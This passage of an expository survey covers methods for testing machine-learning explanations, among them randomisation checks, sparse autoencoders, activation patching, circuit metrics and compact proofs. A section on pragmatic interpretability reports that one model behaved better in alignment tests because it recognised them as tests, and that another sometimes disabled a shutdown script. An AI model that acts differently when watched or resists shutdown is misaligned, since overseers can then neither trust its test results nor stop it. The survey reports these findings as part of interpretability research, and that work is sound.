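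In the loan model, a test's result depends on whether the tester compares the Shapley values or the notice based on them. Suppose an auditor shuffles the weights 4, 3 and 2.5 among the terms H·U, D and I. The six arrangements all give different Shapley values. But H and U always split their weight, so neither gets more than 2, while D and I always get at least 2.5. A notice that lists the two largest values therefore names delinquency and inquiries every time. The auditor could rightly conclude that the notice gives no information about the weights, but not that the same is true of Shapley values.

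Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit, and a correct map of a trained network would highlight it too, so the two maps can match even if the method is sound. They built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in the random one. The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned.

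Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the procedure. First, a common measure of similarity between maps gives its best scores to maps of pure noise, because the noise before randomisation is unrelated to the noise after it. Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the layers above cannot use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When the researchers instead tested the maps by blurring the highlighted regions, Guided Backpropagation clearly did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than both in the randomisation test.

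Failing the test is still serious, because if a method gives the same map for a working network and a random one, nobody can use that map to tell whether the network works. But the criticisms show that the test should not be used to rank methods, since a method that produced only noise would rank first.

### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and at a 5% threshold about 50 in every 1,000 spots will pass by chance.

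Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on explanations has the same problem and a deeper one. They treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, made from a limited number of runs of the model. Like any other estimate, it needs a measure of uncertainty and a null hypothesis, which here is a specific account of how the result could arise without the mechanism that the explanation describes. A randomised network provides one. The researcher runs the whole method on B random networks, scores each resulting explanation and calculates

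p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

As few as 20 random networks can give a p-value below the usual 5% threshold, because the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

They applied this to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Probes of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained embeddings, the vectors a model first uses to represent each word, and randomised the rest of the model. The embeddings alone accounted for about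 45% of the variation in location. The trained model's last layers did better than the random ones, which suggests that the trained layers add some spatial structure of their own.

A trained network can contain information even if a probe reads it no more accurately from that network than from random ones. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words, and it survives a pass through random layers. The comparison therefore tests only whether training made the information easier to read. The claim being tested also depends on which parts of the network are randomized. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the third experiment, isolates what the later layers add.

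The deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of [ distance between the model's answer to q and e's answer to q ]

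In one example, two components, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either is on. Someone could explain the output by A alone, by B alone, or by both, and each explanation would correctly predict the output for every X. More data on inputs and outputs would not show which is right, and neither would preferring the simplest explanation, because the first two are equally simple. Only the third also correctly predicts what happens when A or B is forced on or off. Until researchers test that, they should report all three.

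The probing results are good evidence for using null hypotheses. The wider framework is less tested, and Méloux and colleagues call it tentative. They exempt from it exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses rather than testing them, and studies of what people understand from an explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder's features often come with short descriptions, and researchers score each one by how well another language model can use it to predict when the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score shows that the model being explained has learned the concept described. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models, then scored the descriptions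 of 100 features from each autoencoder.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in another control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random was wider for the smallest model. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks, and in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

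The overlap may arise because even a random network gives the word "papers" a consistent internal pattern, so an autoencoder can learn a "papers" feature that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In random networks, most features responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract. The usual score does not capture this difference. They say they are criticising the score, not claiming that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

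Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder. They set either the directions that detect features or the directions that write them back to random values, and kept those values fixed during training. In a milder version, the writing directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. They report that these baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on identifying known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

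The closest matches mostly come from the milder version, which is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in the model used, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With the writing directions completely fixed, one design explained 58% of the variance in the model's activity instead of 85%, and another design's editing score fell from above 0.7 to around 0.6. But identifying known concepts hardly suffered, and at one setting the fixed and trained versions both scored 0.70, so that test is weak evidence of whether the directions are right.

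A measure of autoencoder quality should rise during training, so Chanin compared autoencoders with earlier versions of themselves. The two benchmarks that Chanin recommends abandoning failed this check. With 500 features deleted, their scores fell as training went on.

### Planted features and suppressors

In Haufe and colleagues' suppressor problem, a feature unrelated to the answer helps a model to cancel noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do with it. In the simplest case, the answer z is +1 or −1, and two sensors read

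x1 = z + noise, x2 = noise

The model x1 − x2 recovers z exactly. Suppose z is 1 and the noise is 3, so the sensors read 4 and 3.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, with both sensors at 0 as the reference | 4 | −3 |
| Fall in the output when that sensor alone is set to 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Covariance with the model's output over many cases | 1 | 0 |

Only the covariance is zero for x2. Wilming and colleagues found the same split in a more general version with imperfectly correlated noise. Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations, LIME and common forms of SHAP all included the suppressor in their explanations. The methods that gave it a score of zero used the statistics of the data as well as the model.

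Keeping only the top features does not solve the problem, because a suppressor can have a larger weight than the sensor that carries the signal. If the noise in the two sensors has correlation c and standard deviations s1 and s2, the best linear model gives x2 a weight of −c·s1/s2 times that of x1. With c = 0.8, s1 = 3 and s2 = 1, the weight of the suppressor, x2, is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as that of x1.

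The suppressor also scores as important in removal tests, which is an error only if the claim is about which features are associated with the answer. Even for such claims, the control is limited because Wilming and colleagues' definition considers one feature at a time. Two features that predict the answer only in combination would both count as unimportant.

The same problem occurs in images. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform, uses artificial images containing a T-shaped or L-shaped block pattern. Smoothing the background makes pixels outside the pattern correlate with pixels inside it. The outside pixels then become suppressors, and explanation methods tend to highlight them.

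A tester can also plant a shortcut in the model, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their wolf classifier. This design has an advantage over planted data because they confirmed on new photographs that the classifier relied on snow. Similarly, Yona and Greenfeld added rectangles or circles to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Each network was 99% accurate, and in the example maps both gradient methods highlighted the object that the network had to identify. Researchers can test language models' accounts of their own answers in a similar way, by adding hints to prompts.

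Researchers test autoencoders on artificial activity generated from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, one design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as happens in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

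### Finding binding sites in DNA

In biology, some known answers occur naturally and don't have to be planted. Transcription factors are proteins that control genes by binding to DNA, often at short characteristic sequences called motifs. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, tested five explanation methods on three DNA models that predict whether a given factor will bind. They used more than 88,000 sequences with motif positions recorded in a database. For each explanation, they found the motif-length stretch of DNA with the highest total score and measured how much of the motif it covered.

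On one of the three models, every method had a median overlap above 0.5 for CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive motif. For GATA1, which has a short motif, and MAX, which the researchers had expected to be easy, the median was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, nearly all the overlaps were close to zero. The methods also disagreed with each other, and the highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.37.

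Zhou and colleagues chose SP1 and TBP because they bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters. A model could predict binding from that mix without finding the motif. A faithful explanation would then highlight the surrounding DNA and score low on overlap with the binding sites in the database. The database records where the protein binds, which may not be what the model uses. Low overlap is therefore strong evidence against using these explanations to locate binding sites, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the model.

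In a removal test, the predictions for these two factors stayed high as the researchers masked the top-ranked positions, whichever method had ranked them. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that no method reliably found what drove the predictions. But the models may keep predicting binding even when most of the sequence is masked, in which case a perfect ranking would also have scored badly.

The benchmark is most persuasive as a warning about selected examples. Zhou and colleagues show one explanation that matches its motif precisely and another that misses completely, and for most factors the misses were far more common. They also surveyed 3,575 genomics papers, using a language model to read and classify them. Yet most of those papers reported only one to three successes, and 86% used a single explanation method.

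### Whether results carry over to natural cases

Planted cases are cleaner than natural ones because the designer decides how many features there are, how strongly they matter and whether they overlap. A method may succeed only because those choices suit it. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to general benchmarks, arguing that a method might find the right pixels in an image and still miss a short motif in a long stretch of DNA.

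The results for autoencoders support the objection, since success in one artificial case did not even carry over to another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoder learned all 50 of its planted features. Heap and colleagues recovered nearly all of 512 features in 256 dimensions when they set the sparsity penalty well. But with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, three of the four leading designs failed.

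Korznikov and colleagues reply that a failure in a simple case matters more, because realistic complications would only make the task harder. This is reasonable if the complications do add difficulty, but an artificial case can also be harder than a real one in some respects. Before counting a failure against a method, a judge should check three things: that some method can recover the answer, that the model uses what the designer planted, and that the planted answer concerns the same claim as the explanation. The TopK result meets the first condition and the snow classifier meets the second. The suppressor example fails the third when the explanation claims only to describe the model.

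If those conditions hold and a method fails, that is a good reason not to rely on it for similar cases. Passing rules out one way the method could be wrong, and is stronger evidence the more closely the control resembles the case at hand, including in the type of model, the number of features and whether they interact. Passing a randomisation test is even weaker evidence, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong about them.

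### A minimal set of controls

1. Score random explanations of the same form and length with the same measure.
2. Replace all the model's weights with random values, repeat the whole method at least 20 times and report how many random models score as well as the real one. Compare the full signed scores as well as the top features. If the real model does no better, do not rely on the score as evidence of what the model learned.
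3. Add a null that fits the claim. If the claim is that later layers compute something, keep the embeddings and randomise the rest. If it concerns what the model learned from the labels, shuffle them and retrain.
4. Plant an answer in data that resemble the real data, and train the same type of model on them. Edit the planted feature to confirm that the model uses it before scoring any explanation. A lender whose model may contain interactions should plant one, such as a penalty that applies only when a short history and high utilisation occur together.
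5. Include a suppressor if anyone will use the explanation to draw conclusions about the world.
6. Choose the cases and the measure before looking at any explanations, and report the whole range of scores, including the failures.

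## Testing explanations of a model's internal workings

When an explanation describes part of a model, a tester can change that part directly without changing the input. This can distinguish between models that behave identically. Suppose two lenders each build a small network that gives the correct loan score for all 16 possible applicants. Both networks pass delinquency and inquiries straight to the output with weights of 3 and 2.5, but they calculate the 4 points for short history and high utilisation differently.

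The joint network uses one hidden unit, a, and adds 4a to the score:

a = max(0, H + U − 1)

The difference network uses three hidden units and adds 2s − 2d − 2e:

s = H + U, d = max(0, H − U), e = max(0, U − H)

Both calculations give 4 when H and U are both present and 0 otherwise. Any test that only edits the application, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, therefore gives the same result for both networks. But the explanation "one unit checks whether the two factors occur together" is true only of the joint network.

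### Replacing a component's value

Activation patching tests such a claim in three runs. The tester first runs the network on one applicant and notes the score. They then run it on a second applicant and record the value of the component being tested. Finally, they run the first applicant again with that component fixed at its value from the second run.

The applicant with all four adverse factors scores 9.5. A second applicant has only high utilisation. In the joint network, a is 1 for the first applicant and 0 for the second. Patching in the 0 lowers the first applicant's score to 5.5, so a contributes 4 points.

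In an interchange intervention, the tester also compares this result with a prediction. The tester writes the explanation as a small causal model, which here computes the score as 4B + 3D + 2.5I, where B is 1 if both factors are present and 0 otherwise. Setting B to its value for the second applicant, 0, gives a predicted score of 5.5. The tester then patches the component that is supposed to represent B and checks whether the network's score is also 5.5.

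| Component patched | Value before and after | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (joint network) | 1, then 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| s (difference network) | 2, then 1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| d (difference network) | 0, then 0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| e (difference network) | 0, then 1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the two scores match. H and U have four possible combinations, so there are 16 ordered pairs of applicants. Patching a gives the predicted score for all 16 pairs, and patching s gives it for 8. If the predictions hold for every pair and every variable, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to interventions as the network does.

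The result also depends on what the tester is allowed to patch. In the difference network, s − d − e equals 2 when both factors are present and 0 otherwise, so patching that combination matches the prediction for all 16 pairs. But this is the sum that the output weights compute, and a similar combination exists in any network with one hidden layer that gets the right answer. Finding it is therefore much weaker evidence about how the network works than finding a single unit.

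### What a circuit has to do

A circuit is a larger claim, that a particular subset of components carries out a behaviour. To test it, researchers switch off, or ablate, everything else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set out the three usual standards. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model when it runs alone. It is complete if the two still behave alike after the tester removes the same parts from both. It is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. For a circuit C in a model M, with F as the output:

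completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every set K of parts of C

minimality: for each part v of C, there is a set K of other parts for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large

Suppose the joint network had a spare copy of a, called b, and added 4 points if either was on. The circuit {a} would be faithful and minimal but not complete, because removing a would reduce the circuit's output to 0 but leave the network's at 4. The circuit {a, b} meets all three standards, so the less sparse explanation is better here. In real models the standards can conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that there may be no circuit that satisfies all three.

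### Different ways of switching components off

A tester can switch a component off by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Testers then often report what share of the model's behaviour the circuit recovers:

share recovered = (circuit's score − score with everything off) / (full score − score with everything off)

Suppose someone proposes s alone as the circuit for the 4 points in the difference network. For an applicant with both factors, the three methods give three answers:

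| Value given to components that are off | Everything off | Only s on | Full network | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Average over the four combinations of H and U | 1 | 3 | 4 | 67% |
| Value for an applicant with only high utilisation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 50% |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found much larger differences in a real model. Their paper, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, re-examines a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers who discovered the circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

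That figure came from averaging the activity of whole components at particular word positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between components instead, the scores were substantially higher. Ablating at every word position lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The original claim specified connections and positions, and the version of the test that best matched it had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

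Scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but differ from it on many individual inputs.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary when its value is replaced with the value from another input, because nothing changes, but it looks essential when its value is set to zero, because that destroys the position information. Three automatic methods had appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers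 defined that circuit with the same kind of ablation the methods used.

A circuit's score means little unless the reader knows which ablation method was used. For the GPT-2 circuit, zero ablation suits a claim that includes how the model predicts that a name should come next. If the claim is only about which name the model predicts when one is needed, activations can be replaced with their averages over similar sentences.

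### A shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fixed these choices in their benchmark, *MIB*, so that researchers could compare methods. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables such as B. It uses four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions.

The circuit track scores methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and the benchmark plots the share recovered at each size. One score is the area between this curve and a line at 100%, so 0 is best. Random circuits scored about 0.7. The best method overall, which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, scored between 0.00 and 0.22.

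A good score on this measure does not guarantee that a method finds the right circuit. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. Guessing would be expected to score 0.5. Patching every connection individually had the best score on the GPT-2 name task (0.02), but on the known circuit it scored 0.28, worse than the random ranking's 0.44. They suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and note that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects.

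In the variable track, the best method was distributed alignment search, which uses the causal model's predictions to learn which directions in the network's activity to patch. On multiple-choice questions, the target variable was the position of the right answer. At the best layer, the network's output matched the causal model's prediction in 84% to 100% of tests. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual dimensions of the network's activity.

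For addition, the researchers looked for a variable that records whether to carry the 1. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If part of a model represents the carry, patching that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The researchers found no convincing evidence of such a part with any method. Results were at chance for Gemma 2 and at most 65% for Llama 3.1. These models may not carry the 1, which would fit the two parallel paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude, or they may represent the carry in a form that the methods could not detect. The track leaves out questions that the model gets wrong, so its results are not evidence about how models make mistakes.

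Later entries to the benchmark did better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped to find circuits, and that non-linear methods substantially improved the search for variables. Non-linear methods are more flexible, so they can find variables that simpler methods miss, but they can also construct a match that reveals little about the model, as s − d − e does in the difference network. Running the same search on randomised networks would help to distinguish these cases.

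### Many explanations that fit equally well

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible circuits and run each one alone.

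Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then tried to describe each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for units that matched their intermediate steps. Both algorithms had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the researchers found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network.

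Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The numbers are large partly because Méloux and colleagues counted any circuit that gave the right answers, so adding a harmless unit to a valid circuit could produce another valid one. Requiring circuits to be complete and minimal would exclude many of them. The lenient standard does not explain the two rival algorithms, though, because both passed the intervention test. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject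 a completely different explanation.

If someone only wants to predict or control a model's output, several explanations may serve equally well. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But a researcher who reports that a network uses a particular algorithm is also claiming that it does not use other algorithms that could produce the same output, and needs evidence against them.

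### Scoring rival explanations by their virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with a dispute of this kind, in which two teams published incompatible accounts of how the same model performs an algorithmic task. They propose choosing between rivals by explanatory virtues, which are qualities that philosophers of science regard as signs of truth. They define several of them mathematically for an explanation E:

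- Accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data it was built to explain.
- Fruitfulness is the probability that E gives to new data.
- Simplicity can be the number of things that E refers to, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it.
- Unification is how much better E predicts many observations together than it predicts them separately.
- E is hard to vary if every small edit to it lowers log(accuracy) − complexity.

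The difference network could be explained in two ways. In the first explanation, s detects whether both factors are present, and d and e do nothing. In the second, s counts the factors, and d and e cancel the points when only one factor is present. Both explanations predict every applicant's score, so they are equally accurate, and the first is simpler.

The two explanations make different predictions on new data. If a tester patches s, d and e in turn, as in the earlier table, the first explanation predicts scores of 5.5, 9.5 and 9.5. The second predicts 7.5, 9.5 and 7.5, which match the actual scores. Suppose each explanation assigns a probability of 0.9 to the result it predicts and 0.1 to any other result that occurs. The second then has a fruitfulness of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and the first has a fruitfulness of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009.

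The second explanation's advantage is a factor of 81, or 6.3 bits. If we now count the three patches as data to explain and measure complexity in bits, the second explanation has the better total as long as its description is less than 6.3 bits longer than the first's. Adding exceptions to the first explanation could cover its failed predictions, but each exception would make it more complex.

This is useful for organising a comparison, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity and that the virtues can conflict. Few circuit explanations come with probabilities, so evaluators usually have to supply their own. An explanation can also be hard to vary and still be wrong, because the definition compares it only with close variants of itself.

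Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate existing methods. They find that circuit researchers value accuracy and testable predictions but do poorly on unification, because they usually explain one behaviour at a time. They rate compact proofs, a method that Jaburi has helped to develop, most favourably.

### Judging an explanation by the proof it permits

Compact proofs are based on the idea that someone who understands a model can prove facts about it without checking every input. To prove that no applicant scores above 9.5 in the loan model, one could check all 16 applicants or add the largest values of the three terms, 4 + 3 + 2.5. A less faithful explanation, in which H and U can each add 4 separately, gives a similarly short proof but a looser bound of 13.5.

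Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models give much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. They then turned this explanation into proofs that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. Wherever the explanation left something out, they assumed the worst case.

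| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the model's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third takes 16 times fewer than the second but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points, because the explanation is only approximately true. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length that assume attention depends only on the size of a number. The guarantees tended to be better for models that fit this assumption more closely. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, how closely the model fit the assumption accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

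This standard is stricter than ablation because it covers every input and allows no favourable assumptions about the unexplained parts. It also rewards explanations that are both short and accurate, without anyone having to weight the two.

The main objection to testing explanations with short proofs is that the method may not work for models that people use. Small errors in different parts of a network often cancel out, but unless we can explain why, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases. They also acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively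 new insights into the models. For now, failure to find a short proof is weak evidence against an explanation of a large model.

### Success on tasks and understanding for its own sake

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for judging research on models' internals by whether it solves concrete problems. The company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. In hindsight, the team thought these measurements had taught it little, because nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error meant. It learned more from specific tasks. For example, it predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and found this mostly false.

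The team's main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it detected that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this detection while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than sparse autoencoder features.

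Success on a task is evidence for an explanation only if the task would be hard without a correct explanation. The Claude result supports the claim that the pattern affects behaviour in tests, but Google DeepMind notes that the researchers' understanding of the model was highly incomplete. It also warns that such an intervention may have side effects that look like the intended result. Researchers tested an explanation more directly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, as this explanation predicted.

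Tasks can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that once researchers have to beat simpler methods on a task, the work that survives is whatever improved the score, whether or not it produced understanding. A critical commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The Google DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

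Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends full understanding as a goal. Gao compares it to using a debugger instead of print statements, because a debugger can reveal wrong assumptions that programmers did not know they were making. Gao also argues that understanding why a safety method works would help researchers predict whether it will work on future models. Gao disputes that this research lacks feedback. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of circuits, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

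As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The GPT-2 name circuit, for behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. But the simpler circuits come from models trained from scratch to have sparse connections, so they do not show that existing models can be explained as simply. A reply to Gao's post argues that complete understanding cannot be achieved, because one would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model invalidates the explanation. Meeting the completeness standard for a circuit requires showing the same thing on a smaller scale.

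*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes combining the two approaches by training an AI assistant on tasks that require knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions. The assistant would have to pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. But these concepts and the assistant's answers would also be explanations, so someone would still have to test them, for instance by running interventions that the assistant had not seen in training.

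## Measuring whether an explanation improves decisions and deserves trust

An explanation can be true of a model and still not help the person who reads it. A credit officer who reviews a model's predictions wants to catch its mistakes. To test directly whether an explanation helps, researchers can compare the officer's decisions with and without it. They rarely do this, and only 11% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed claimed to include a study with users.

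### An explanation as information for a decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it can improve performance on a stated decision task. The evaluator specifies the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the utility of each action in each state. In one of their examples, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy without knowing whether the patient has the disease. Ordering the biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. Skipping it scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1 either way.

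The calculation imagines an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each piece of information goes with each state and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. If V is the information available, this person's average score is

R(V) = average over v of [ max over actions a of the expected utility of a, given v ]

With no information about the individual case, the ideal decision-maker takes whichever action is best on average and scores R(none). Let X be everything in the case file, Z the explanation, J the decisions people make without the explanation, and B the average utility that real people achieve. Guo and colleagues define three main quantities:

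| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(none) | The most that anyone could gain from the case file |
| Potential complementary value | R(X) − R(J) | The part of the file's value that people's own decisions do not capture |
| Behavioural value | B(with Z) − B(without Z) | The change in real decisions when people receive the explanation |

The theoretic and complementary values do not depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the model's input and prediction does not help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such explanations can help people only because people do not fully use the information they already have. No one can therefore perform better than R(X), and if R(X) is barely above R(none), no explanation can help much on that task.

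The evaluator compares particular explanations by calculating R(Z) − R(none), the explanation's value by itself, and R(J and Z) − R(J), the value it adds to people's own decisions. Measuring the behavioural value requires an experiment that randomly assigns explanations.

Suppose a lender's model predicts whether each of 100 borrowers will default, and 80 of its predictions are right. A reviewer can accept or override each prediction, and the utility of each decision is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The unknown state is whether each prediction is right. The explanation flags 16 predictions as doubtful, of which 12 are wrong and 4 are right.

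| Information and how it is used | Predictions overridden | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, R(none) | 0 | 80 |
| Flags alone, R(Z) | All 16 flagged | 80 + 12 − 4 = 88 |
| Reviewer's own judgement, R(J) | 9 errors | 80 + 9 = 89 |
| Judgement and flags, used ideally, R(J and Z) | The same 9 errors | 89 |
| Flags, with the reviewer following all of them | All 16 flagged | 88 |

By itself, the explanation adds 8 correct answers. But this reviewer spots 9 of the 12 flagged errors unaided, with no false alarms. The other seven flags mark three errors and four correct predictions, so overriding all seven predictions would result in one fewer correct answer. The ideal decision-maker ignores these seven flags, so the explanation adds nothing to the reviewer's judgement. If the reviewer sees the flags and follows every one, the behavioural value is −1.

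These counts do not determine R(X). If the full files allowed 95 correct answers, the theoretic value would be 15 and the potential complementary value 6. The flags might still help the reviewer reach some of those 6 indirectly. If they prompted the reviewer to look again at the seven files, and the reviewer then distinguished the errors from the correct predictions, the total would rise to 92. Finding out whether this happens requires an experiment.

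Whether the flags are worth following also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong prediction were twice as bad as overriding a right one, the reviewer's 11 missed errors would count as 22. Following every flag would leave 8 missed errors and 4 right predictions overridden, for a total of 8 × 2 + 4 = 20, so following the flags would now be better. When the utilities are uncertain, Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the worst case over a family of possible scoring rules.

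### Applying the measure to earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Much of the benefit of highlighting may therefore have come from something other than information about the model, such as closer reading.

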